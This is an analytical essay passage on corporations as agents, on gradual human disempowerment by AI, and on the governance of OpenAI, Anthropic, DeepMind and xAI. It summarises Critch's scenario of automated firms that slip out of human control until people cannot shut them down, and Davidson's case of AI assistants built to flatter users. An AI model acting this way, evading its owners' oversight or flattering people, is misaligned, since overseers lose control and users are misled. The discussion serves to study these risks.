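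*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argued that the comparison was sound because economists already model organisations as having preferences, and because organisations are highly effective at getting results. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, doubted that organisations counted as intelligences, because they are less versatile than a person.

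Some people conclude from the comparison that society should control companies far more tightly. Others conclude that superintelligent machines would be nothing to fear, since companies have made people richer without killing everyone. Both conclusions assume that companies have roughly the abilities a superintelligent machine would have.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, tested that assumption in *Are corporations superintelligent?*, using Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A company comes closest to the collective kind, because it can split a large job, such as designing a smartphone, among many people. It lacks superhuman speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. It also lacks superhuman quality of thought, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. One reader replied that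 ordinary people, if organised cleverly enough, might overcome both limits, but gave no example of a group that had.

Adding more people makes up only slowly for lower-quality ideas. Suppose, for example, that a company collects one idea from each person and uses the best, and that the ideas' values average 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

| People asked | Average value of the best idea |
|---|---|
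| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |

Going from 10 people to 1,000 raises the result by only about 26 points. Even this overstates what a company can do, because it assumes people think independently and managers recognise the best idea. In practice a company can use only the ideas its decision-makers understand well enough to approve. It also can't react faster than the people in it, which gives courts and regulators time to respond.

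AI weakens all of these limits. A company that lets AI models propose, judge and carry out plans can act at the models' speed, and it is no longer restricted to ideas its managers understand well enough to approve. The comparison describes the East India Company and Ford poorly, but it becomes more accurate as companies automate.

Critics also deny that a company is one agent. They see it as a crowd of people with different aims, and argue that few large companies consistently maximise anything, even shareholder value. Leggett (2021) took nearly the opposite view, calling corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) quote his article in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

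The disagreement matters because Omohundro's argument relies on consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro thought that competitors push agents towards consistency by exploiting such mistakes, an idea that resembles the selection argument. But he also said that a group is often irrational as a whole because each of its parts is rational in its own way.

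A board can easily end up with preferences like the traveller's. Suppose that three directors disagree about how to use a new data centre.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Train a new model | Sell to customers | Drug research |
| Director B | Sell to customers | Drug research | Train a new model |
| Director C | Drug research | Train a new model | Sell to customers |

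Two of the three directors prefer training to selling, two prefer selling to drug research, and two prefer drug research to training. If the board could always reopen the question, it would keep changing its plan and paying for each change. Real boards avoid this by voting in a fixed order and then stopping, but then the order decides the result. If the directors first choose between selling and drug research, and then compare the winner with training, they will train a model. If they first choose between training and selling, they will choose drug research in the second vote.

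The objection therefore gives some support to the leadership view, because in a divided company whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. It weakens the convergence view less than it seems to. All three directors want the data centre, and a second one would ease their quarrel. People who can't agree on a purpose can often still agree to acquire more resources, as Cyert and March's account of bargaining inside firms would suggest. A company may pursue money and compute as steadily as the chess robot does, even if they serve no single goal.

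### Processes that outlast the people in them

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought that looking for the responsible agent could distract people from the danger. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he described "robust agent-agnostic processes". A process is agent-agnostic if we can describe it without saying which people, firms or machines carry it out. It is robust if it continues when some of them leave or refuse to take part. In a price war between airlines, for example, if one chief executive resigns in protest, the successor faces the same rivals charging the same fares. Critch's idea extends the structural view from a single firm to a whole economy.

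In his main illustration, a story about a "production web", several technology companies sell AI software that helps managers run their businesses. The software is so good that managers let it direct their staff, and it soon replaces managers at every level, including executives. Companies that automate more can negotiate and deliver faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. Automated firms in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing come to supply everything the others need, and they can operate without outside input. One of them then develops software that does engineering, including improving the management software. Most of the remaining workers retire on generous terms.

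For a while people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies, since human banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts see low prices and find no harm to consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies have no use for farmland, drinking water or oxygen, and gradually use up or destroy them until nobody can survive.

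No person or machine in the story intends this outcome. In Critch's second version, companies automate engineering before management, and the story ends the same way. He wanted to show that it makes little difference which firms are involved or in what order events happen.

Alexander had already described a self-sufficient machine economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He compared it to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons, use the weapons to conquer territory, and mine the territory for more resources. Critch and Stuart Russell later explained that such a loop might be dangerous because its companies would have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being" (quoted in Kulveit and colleagues).

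The process would work only if slower companies lost, so its robustness depends on competition. Competition constrains followers much more than leaders, and a company well ahead of its rivals could keep its managers and deal with slower partners without losing. The scenario therefore requires several companies at about the same level, or a leader that wants to automate anyway.

The story also requires that owners fail to intervene. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that it depends on AI systems that do not really serve the people they work for. Systems that did would tell shareholders where events were leading, and the shareholders would intervene because they don't want to die. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what its developers or users want. When the argument returned in 2025, the main dispute was whether aligned systems would be enough to prevent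 such an outcome.

### Why firms and states need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors give the most detailed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue in six steps that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved gradually and no AI system tried to seize power.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
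2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying to, because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
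5. Losses in one system spread to others, because companies can use money to change laws, and laws can bring companies more money.
6. The losses could add up until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, possibly even to keep themselves alive.

The second step applies resource dependence. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy. A coffee company can serve its customers well without caring about them, as long as it wants their money, which they have mainly because some other company needs their work. If AI does the work instead, wages stop, and companies have less reason to produce what former workers want.

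Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would replace human workers with AI. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose to competitors that don't. A firm can copy a trained AI model for the cost of the compute, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. And once a firm expects to automate a job, it has little reason to train anyone to do it, so fewer people learn the skill and automation becomes more necessary.

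Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who treats soldiers too badly, or orders them to fire on crowds that include their relatives, risks a refusal. AI could collect information, guard buildings and fight without refusing, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

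*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, also compares AI to natural resource wealth. Some countries rich in oil or minerals become poorer and less free than one would expect, which economists call the "resource curse". The government neglects its citizens because its income doesn't depend on whether they are educated and productive. Drago and Laine argue that AI would give every government and large company this kind of income. They expect companies to replace workers from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior staff and eventually by replacing executives.

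Norway avoided the resource curse because it already had a strong democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Institutions can therefore protect people whose labour a state doesn't need, at least if the institutions come first. But being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. The East India Company relied on Bengal's taxpayers for most of its new income and still taxed them heavily after the famine. Those taxpayers had no vote, no shares in the Company and no easy way to withhold payment. The ability to withhold something that a ruler or company needs seems to protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* is most persuasive about workers and soldiers, who have that ability now and could lose it.

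Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, this would only move the problem. People would then depend entirely on the government for money, at a time when the government no longer depended on them.

### Would the people in charge lose control too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, agreed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that most people could lose influence to those who own AI companies or run governments. But he saw little reason why those owners and rulers would lose it too. He argued that if AIs earn no wages, all the income goes to people who own capital, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them.

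Davidson asked why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies would compete so hard that they all lost power. They would have superintelligent advisers warning them of the danger, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. He guessed that a future in which all humans lose power, even though their AIs are aligned, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

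Kulveit replied that even now, a few dozen people don't really control a large state or corporation. The person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than it serves them. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money, but now he has almost no control over either. An AI loyal to a government as an institution could leave ministers in a similar position, approving whatever the AI proposed. An AI loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

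This applies the structural view to the people at the top, but history supports it less than Kulveit's example implies. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their powers slowly and without noticing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and their successors overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. If that comparison is right, rulers would probably notice they were losing control, and some would fight.

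Other critics of the paper argued that if everyone had a capable AI adviser that faithfully represented them, it could warn them when a new way of running a company would leave its owners powerless, and they would choose a different one. The adviser could also invest their money as well as any rival AI, so they would keep their share of the world's wealth. These critics thought that even without perfect cooperation, shareholders and directors who wanted to keep their own power would be enough to leave some humans in control.

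One co-author doubted that good advice would lead to good decisions, because political leaders already often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Another thought that some leaders would knowingly accept the loss. They might take a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left their AI free to do anything. People who refused would have less power in the meantime, so they would face pressure to accept too. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

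A defender of the paper described the competitive pressure as a race between two teams. The first asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, and the second asks for the same but requires that its human members stay in charge. The first team wins, but its human members lose control of it.

The size of the handicap matters a great deal. Suppose two companies start out equal, but the first grows by 20 percent a year and human control reduces the second's growth to 18 percent. The first will take about 131 years to become nine times as large as the second. If the rates are 100 and 50 percent, it will take less than eight years. In that time the second company still grows about 22-fold, so its owners would be much richer but own a far smaller share of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". It becomes absolute only if the larger company can take things that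 people need, such as land and energy, or outbid the smaller one for them.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own position. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are not fully loyal either, and companies find that customers prefer assistants that flatter them. Developers stop offering honest ones, partly because honest AIs make the developers look bad. The hundreds of people who could stop this disagree with one another and have persuaded themselves that nothing is wrong. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He thought that employees would want honest AI for their own use, and that researchers would have years to improve the systems with AI's help.

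Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued that law and markets would continue to influence AI systems after people stopped working. AIs that trade with one another need enforceable contracts and secure property, so they would have a reason to support the legal system that also protects what people own. People could then live on what they own, as retired people already live on their savings.

Kulveit and colleagues had two answers to arguments of this kind. The first is that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments can't, so they have more to lose from a single change in the law. The second comes from an essay by Beren Millidge, which they cite. English landowners were rich and politically dominant at the start of the industrial revolution, but they lost power to the entrepreneurs who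 built factories. Millidge argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly, because new kinds of capital can become more important than the old.

Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing about people's comfort than about their influence. Most participants in the dispute accept that employees would lose much of their hold over the companies they work for. A chief executive who needs a thousand engineers has to offer them a purpose they can accept, which would no longer be necessary if the company needed only compute. Galbraith's account of the technostructure also suggests this. The executive would still need money, chips and the government's permission, so investors, suppliers and officials would keep their hold.

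## AI companies founded to serve a mission, 2010 to 2025

The founders of several leading AI companies worried from the start that investors would decide what their companies pursued. They gave the companies missions, such as making advanced AI safe or sharing its benefits, and designed unusual legal structures to protect those missions from the pursuit of profit. Over the same years, the cost of the compute they needed rose from sums a few rich donors could cover to billions of dollars. These companies are therefore a good test of whether founders can keep a company pursuing a goal by writing it into the company's governing documents.

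### DeepMind asks for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The company had almost nothing to sell, so it lived on investors' money, and Hassabis disliked the time he spent raising it. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about him, he was unenthusiastic about joining Google but resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million.

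DeepMind's founders refused a higher bid when they sold to Google, which is decent evidence that they cared about more than the price. They also obtained conditions, including an ethics board and a promise that Google would not put their technology to military use. But Google now owned all the shares and paid for the research, so DeepMind's main remaining leverage to enforce those conditions was that its researchers could leave.

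DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure for their most sensitive research. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Two years later, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The condition on military use did not last either. By 2026 Google was agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

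The structural view explains this case easily because one owner held the votes, the money and the compute. A company with no owner would be a harder test of that view.

### OpenAI as a charity

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, partly so that Google would not be alone in building AGI. They made it a nonprofit and announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but donations eventually totaled only about $130 million.

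OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to whom its directors could owe the duty that the Dodge brothers enforced against Henry Ford. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors or a state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation described its purpose as funding AI research and technology that would benefit the public.

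In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI named humanity as its main beneficiary. It promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI also said that it had to be at the forefront of AI capabilities to influence how AGI turned out, and that it expected to need substantial resources. Its stated goal therefore gave it a reason to seek money and compute, much as the convergence view predicts.

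The founders had already discussed how to raise far more than donors would give. A lawsuit that Musk later brought made notes from 2017 public, and OpenAI quoted them at length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In September 2017 Musk agreed that OpenAI should add a for-profit company, and he registered one. The talks collapsed when the other founders refused to give him full control.

By November, Brockman and Sutskever most wanted a for-profit public benefit corporation with suitable controls. Their second choice was a nonprofit with plenty of funding, and their third was to leave and start something of their own. They needed at most $150 million for 2018, and Brockman noted that more money would not have sped up their work. But they told Musk they would eventually need $10 billion, which he thought no donor would provide. A defendant chose these extracts to help its case, so they are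 better evidence of what the founders discussed than of their motives.

### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. The board of the OpenAI nonprofit controlled the company. Everyone who invested signed a statement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

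OpenAI's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that they were by then single-digit multiples. The table compares the original cap with a hypothetical cap of nine times, for an investment of $10 million.

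| What the stake would earn without a cap | Investor's share, cap of 100 times | Nonprofit's share | Investor's share, cap of 9 times | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $90 million | $910 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $90 million | $4.91 billion |

Under OpenAI's cap of 100 times, an investor who put in $10 million would gain from each extra dollar of profit, just as an ordinary shareholder does, until the investment had earned $1 billion. The cap therefore determined who would own an enormous fortune if one appeared, but did little to weaken the pursuit of profit before then. OpenAI could also change the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, reaching about 620 times after ten years.

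In March 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees and planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products. It hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to earn a return. It began selling access to its models in June 2020.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI licensed technology to fund its mission and would refuse any licence that conflicted with it. On that account, profit was a constraint rather than the goal, as it is for Baumol's sales maximiser. But a company that was starting to treat profit as its goal could have said the same, and OpenAI had no surplus whose use would show which kind of company it was.

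### The hold of cloud and chip suppliers

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation survives by satisfying the groups that supply what it needs. A supplier has more power over the organisation if the organisation can't do without the resource, if the supplier can decide who gets it, and if there are few other sources. The supplier has less power if it needs the organisation in return. A bakery that buys all its flour from one mill depends on that mill, but the mill has less power over the bakery if it has no other bakery nearby to sell to.

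Pfeffer and Salancik called the result resource dependence. Managers can reduce this dependence by finding a second supplier, merging with the first, giving it a board seat or lobbying for different rules. A supplier need not withhold the resource, as long as its threat to do so is believable.

Compute meets all three conditions for a strong hold. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, obtained internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) combines these documents with published figures for three partnerships.

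| Partnership | Investment by the cloud company | Developer's commitment to buy its cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's last $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers came back to them as spending on cloud services. Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spending more than that on Google's cloud. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, because if its partner ran out of money, it could use the computing capacity itself or sell it to someone else.

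The developers had few other sources of money or computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in the next two years. Cloud companies were short of chips even for existing customers, and some developers had waited months to rent them. Changing supplier was also slow. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their clouds, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

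The contracts gave the cloud companies some influence over more than price. At least one developer had to tell its partner about important decisions in advance. Another could not release a new model on its own service before making it available on its partner's cloud. Several cloud companies also had rights to their partners' technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI vanished, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue its work.

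But the cloud companies needed the developers too. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own models could compete, and another wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a rival's chips. FTC staff found that the companies had used their influence to varying degrees. The documents show that suppliers could press developers towards profit, but not how often they did.

### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

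On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to do this and no duty to make money for anyone. Microsoft then promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to resign. Outside investors who had been about to buy employees' shares backed away, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Within five days, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

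Resource dependence explains this well. The board legally controlled OpenAI, but the employees and Microsoft controlled what it needed to operate. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The charter arguably supported them, but closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, which already had rights to the technology.

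Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement at OpenAI are good evidence of who could overrule the board, but weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The old directors' reason for dismissing Altman would apply at any company, and they explained it badly. A board that had openly refused to release a dangerous model might have kept more of its staff's support.

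### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described how a company can lose a social aim that its own shareholders support, a process they called "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share more than the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder with one share would pay $50 to prevent the pollution. But if her decision has a one in a thousand chance of settling the outcome, refusing the offer costs her $10 for an expected benefit of 5 cents. She sells, and so do others who feel the same. Directors who foresee this may have the company start polluting first to keep the bidder away.

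OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, and neither faced a bid of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore proposes a different cause. It argues that the founders defended their missions against shareholders, although the main threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also owned large stakes in future profits. An ordinary shareholder can sell or complain, but a superstakeholder can also withdraw skilled labour or compute. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

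OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in Altman's return. In February 2024 they sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Someone with shares worth $1 million at the earlier price could have missed a gain of about $1.8 million if Altman had not returned.

The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as speculation. Employees may have signed the letter because they stood to become rich, trusted Altman, or thought the directors had behaved badly, and any of these motives would have produced the same letter. We would learn more from employees who had no shares, but OpenAI paid most of its staff partly in equity because it could not easily match rich companies' salaries.

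Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. The notes from 2017 record a wish for a for-profit company before any employee or supplier owned a share of one, so superstakeholders can't explain why OpenAI created those shares, though they can explain why the board lost in 2023. The chapter itself questions whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to developing AI safely, and if they weren't, the company didn't drift from that commitment.

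As a remedy, the chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets. It notes that whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, and that employees might collect their shares years before a harm appeared. It also considers bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals. These would let a developer pay staff in cash instead of shares, but only if enough investors bought them.

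### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would own a large stake but no longer have control. Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman conceded to Fortune (2025) that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company".

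OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. Its *Our structure* lists holdings that imply the whole company is worth about $500 billion.

| Holder | Share | Approximate value | Main powers and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | Can use OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
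| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | Own the same type of stock as the others |

OpenAI removed its profit caps. In 2019 it had expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and employees, and all of the excess would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up this claim in exchange for a fixed 26% share. As an illustration, if the caps had totaled $500 billion and the company eventually paid out $600 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old terms and would receive $156 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old terms and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. It also has a warrant for extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold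 after 15 years, which would recover part of the difference. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably much worse in the case of extreme success, which the founders designed the cap for.

Investors also gained access to AGI. OpenAI had promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. Under the new agreement, according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that an independent panel has verified as AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services. OpenAI could now look for compute elsewhere, as Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected it to do, but it also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

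The Foundation has strong formal control of the company. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* notes that the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board, so nearly all the people who could replace the company's directors were company directors themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, and OpenAI promised that within a year the Foundation would have a second director who wasn't on the company's board. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' interests with its public purpose, but the public can't sue them for balancing them badly.

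The final terms of OpenAI's restructuring reflected what different outsiders controlled. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring. Investors got uncapped returns. The attorneys general could block the restructuring, and the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general.

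Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, as reported in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

### Anthropic's trust and xAI's discarded status

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They thought this legal form was too weak by itself, because it permits directors to weigh the public interest against profit but still lets shareholders elect and remove the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust meant to remedy this, which the company had been developing since its first funding round and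 completed in 2023.

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares with almost no financial value. The shares let its five trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. In the original design, the trust would gain this majority in May 2027, or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion if that came sooner. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve for one year, and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic expected them to stay out of ordinary business and intervene only in rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to be first to market with a model that might be dangerous.

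The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce its terms. These shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises over time, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how large it was, which is one reason the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was sceptical. Anthropic's defence is that the trust was an experiment and the founders needed a way to correct a bad design.

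Anthropic would depend on other companies for compute even if nobody could amend its trust. Amazon and Google reportedly own non-voting shares, so they could not elect directors even without the trust. Their influence comes from chips and cloud contracts, over which the trustees have no special power. The founders had also made commercial success part of the mission. As Morley and colleagues put it, Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

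Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, whose stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* says the company had to publish a yearly report on that effect. xAI had given up the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Hardly anyone noticed the change. CNBC discovered it in state records more than a year later, and Fortune still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025. If a company can drop its public purpose without customers, investors or journalists noticing, that purpose probably constrained it very little.

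### Whether the frontier requires profit maximisation

A version of the selection argument would explain these histories without referring to anyone's motives. Training a leading model costs billions, only investors can supply that much, and they choose the companies that promise the most profit. Companies that put a mission first therefore fall behind, and only profit maximisers remain at the frontier.

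OpenAI's history supports the first half of this argument. Donations of about $130 million could not have paid for even one of the models Amodei described in 2024. But investors need only a return better than their alternatives, which can be less than the highest return a company could produce, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to promise to maximise profit. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits in some form since 2019, and the FTC reports a cap of $92 billion on Microsoft's profit, about seven times its investment. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and led the industry with a nonprofit board in charge. Anthropic then reached the frontier with a trust that was due to elect most of its board.

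Dutta and Radner's model helps explain why the terms later became harder. In their model, the best firms can keep some freedom because investors have nowhere better to put their money. By 2025 several developers were offering uncapped shares, so investors who accepted a cap were giving up more than they had in 2019. Competition for capital can therefore weaken a mission's protections even if no developer fails. It might also make developers more alike, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect.

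### Drift, ambition or necessity

If either amoral drift or the frontier argument is right, the founders gave in to outside pressure. But the founders may have wanted scale from the start and used the nonprofit to attract researchers and goodwill. Or the mission may have required the money, in which case the goal never changed. Most of the record fits either account, but a few events help distinguish them.

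The founders' refusal of Musk in 2017 suggests that they did not simply want scale. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said he had supplied about 70 percent of the cash donations. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which had far more money, but the founders preferred to keep it an underfunded nonprofit. They may have feared one man controlling AGI, or they may have wanted to stay in charge themselves.

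The December 2024 plan is harder to explain by the need for funding. If OpenAI gave up only what it had to in order to fund its mission, it should have defended the nonprofit's control and bargained away the profit cap. It offered to give up both. After the attorneys general objected, it kept the nonprofit in control and still completed the restructuring on which SoftBank's money depended, so giving up control had not been necessary, at least for that money. The directors may honestly have misjudged what investors would accept, but they were more willing to give up the mission's main protection than the need for funding would explain.

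Anthropic's founders are the best evidence that leaders make some difference. They faced the same costs and relied on similar suppliers, yet they raised billions while giving trustees a growing share of the board. Although they left OpenAI with strong views about safety, they still built a company that sold models, rented compute from the largest cloud companies and competed at the frontier. The convergence view explains that similarity better than amoral drift does, because the founders planned for commercial success from the beginning.

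Dropping xAI's benefit status looks like a founder's choice. Nobody is known to have demanded it of Musk, and Anthropic's fundraising suggests that investors had no great objection to the status. The decision is weak evidence about xAI's effective goal, though, because the company would have given up very little by either keeping the status or dropping it.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing and help a safer rival would be a much better test. By keeping it, the company would lose money, compute and influence at once, and neither ambition nor drift would lead anyone to do that. OpenAI had not invoked the promise by the end of 2025. The charter suggests, as a typical trigger, that the rival have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether any rival meets that condition.

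## Listings, delayed releases and refused contracts in 2026

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had not faced a case that would test its promise to stop competing and help a safer rival. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced smaller versions of that choice, between their stated missions and money or a lead over rivals. Mission statements are little help in predicting what a company will do in such cases. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three promise to benefit humanity, although the companies' ownership differs greatly.

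*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University and thought the real test of Anthropic's promises would come when public benefit "becomes costly". But even a costly decision is weak evidence if a government or supplier forced it, or if another motive would also explain it.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

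Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors paid $83 a share, or $93.5 billion in all, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Many news reports give $81.3 billion, which leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

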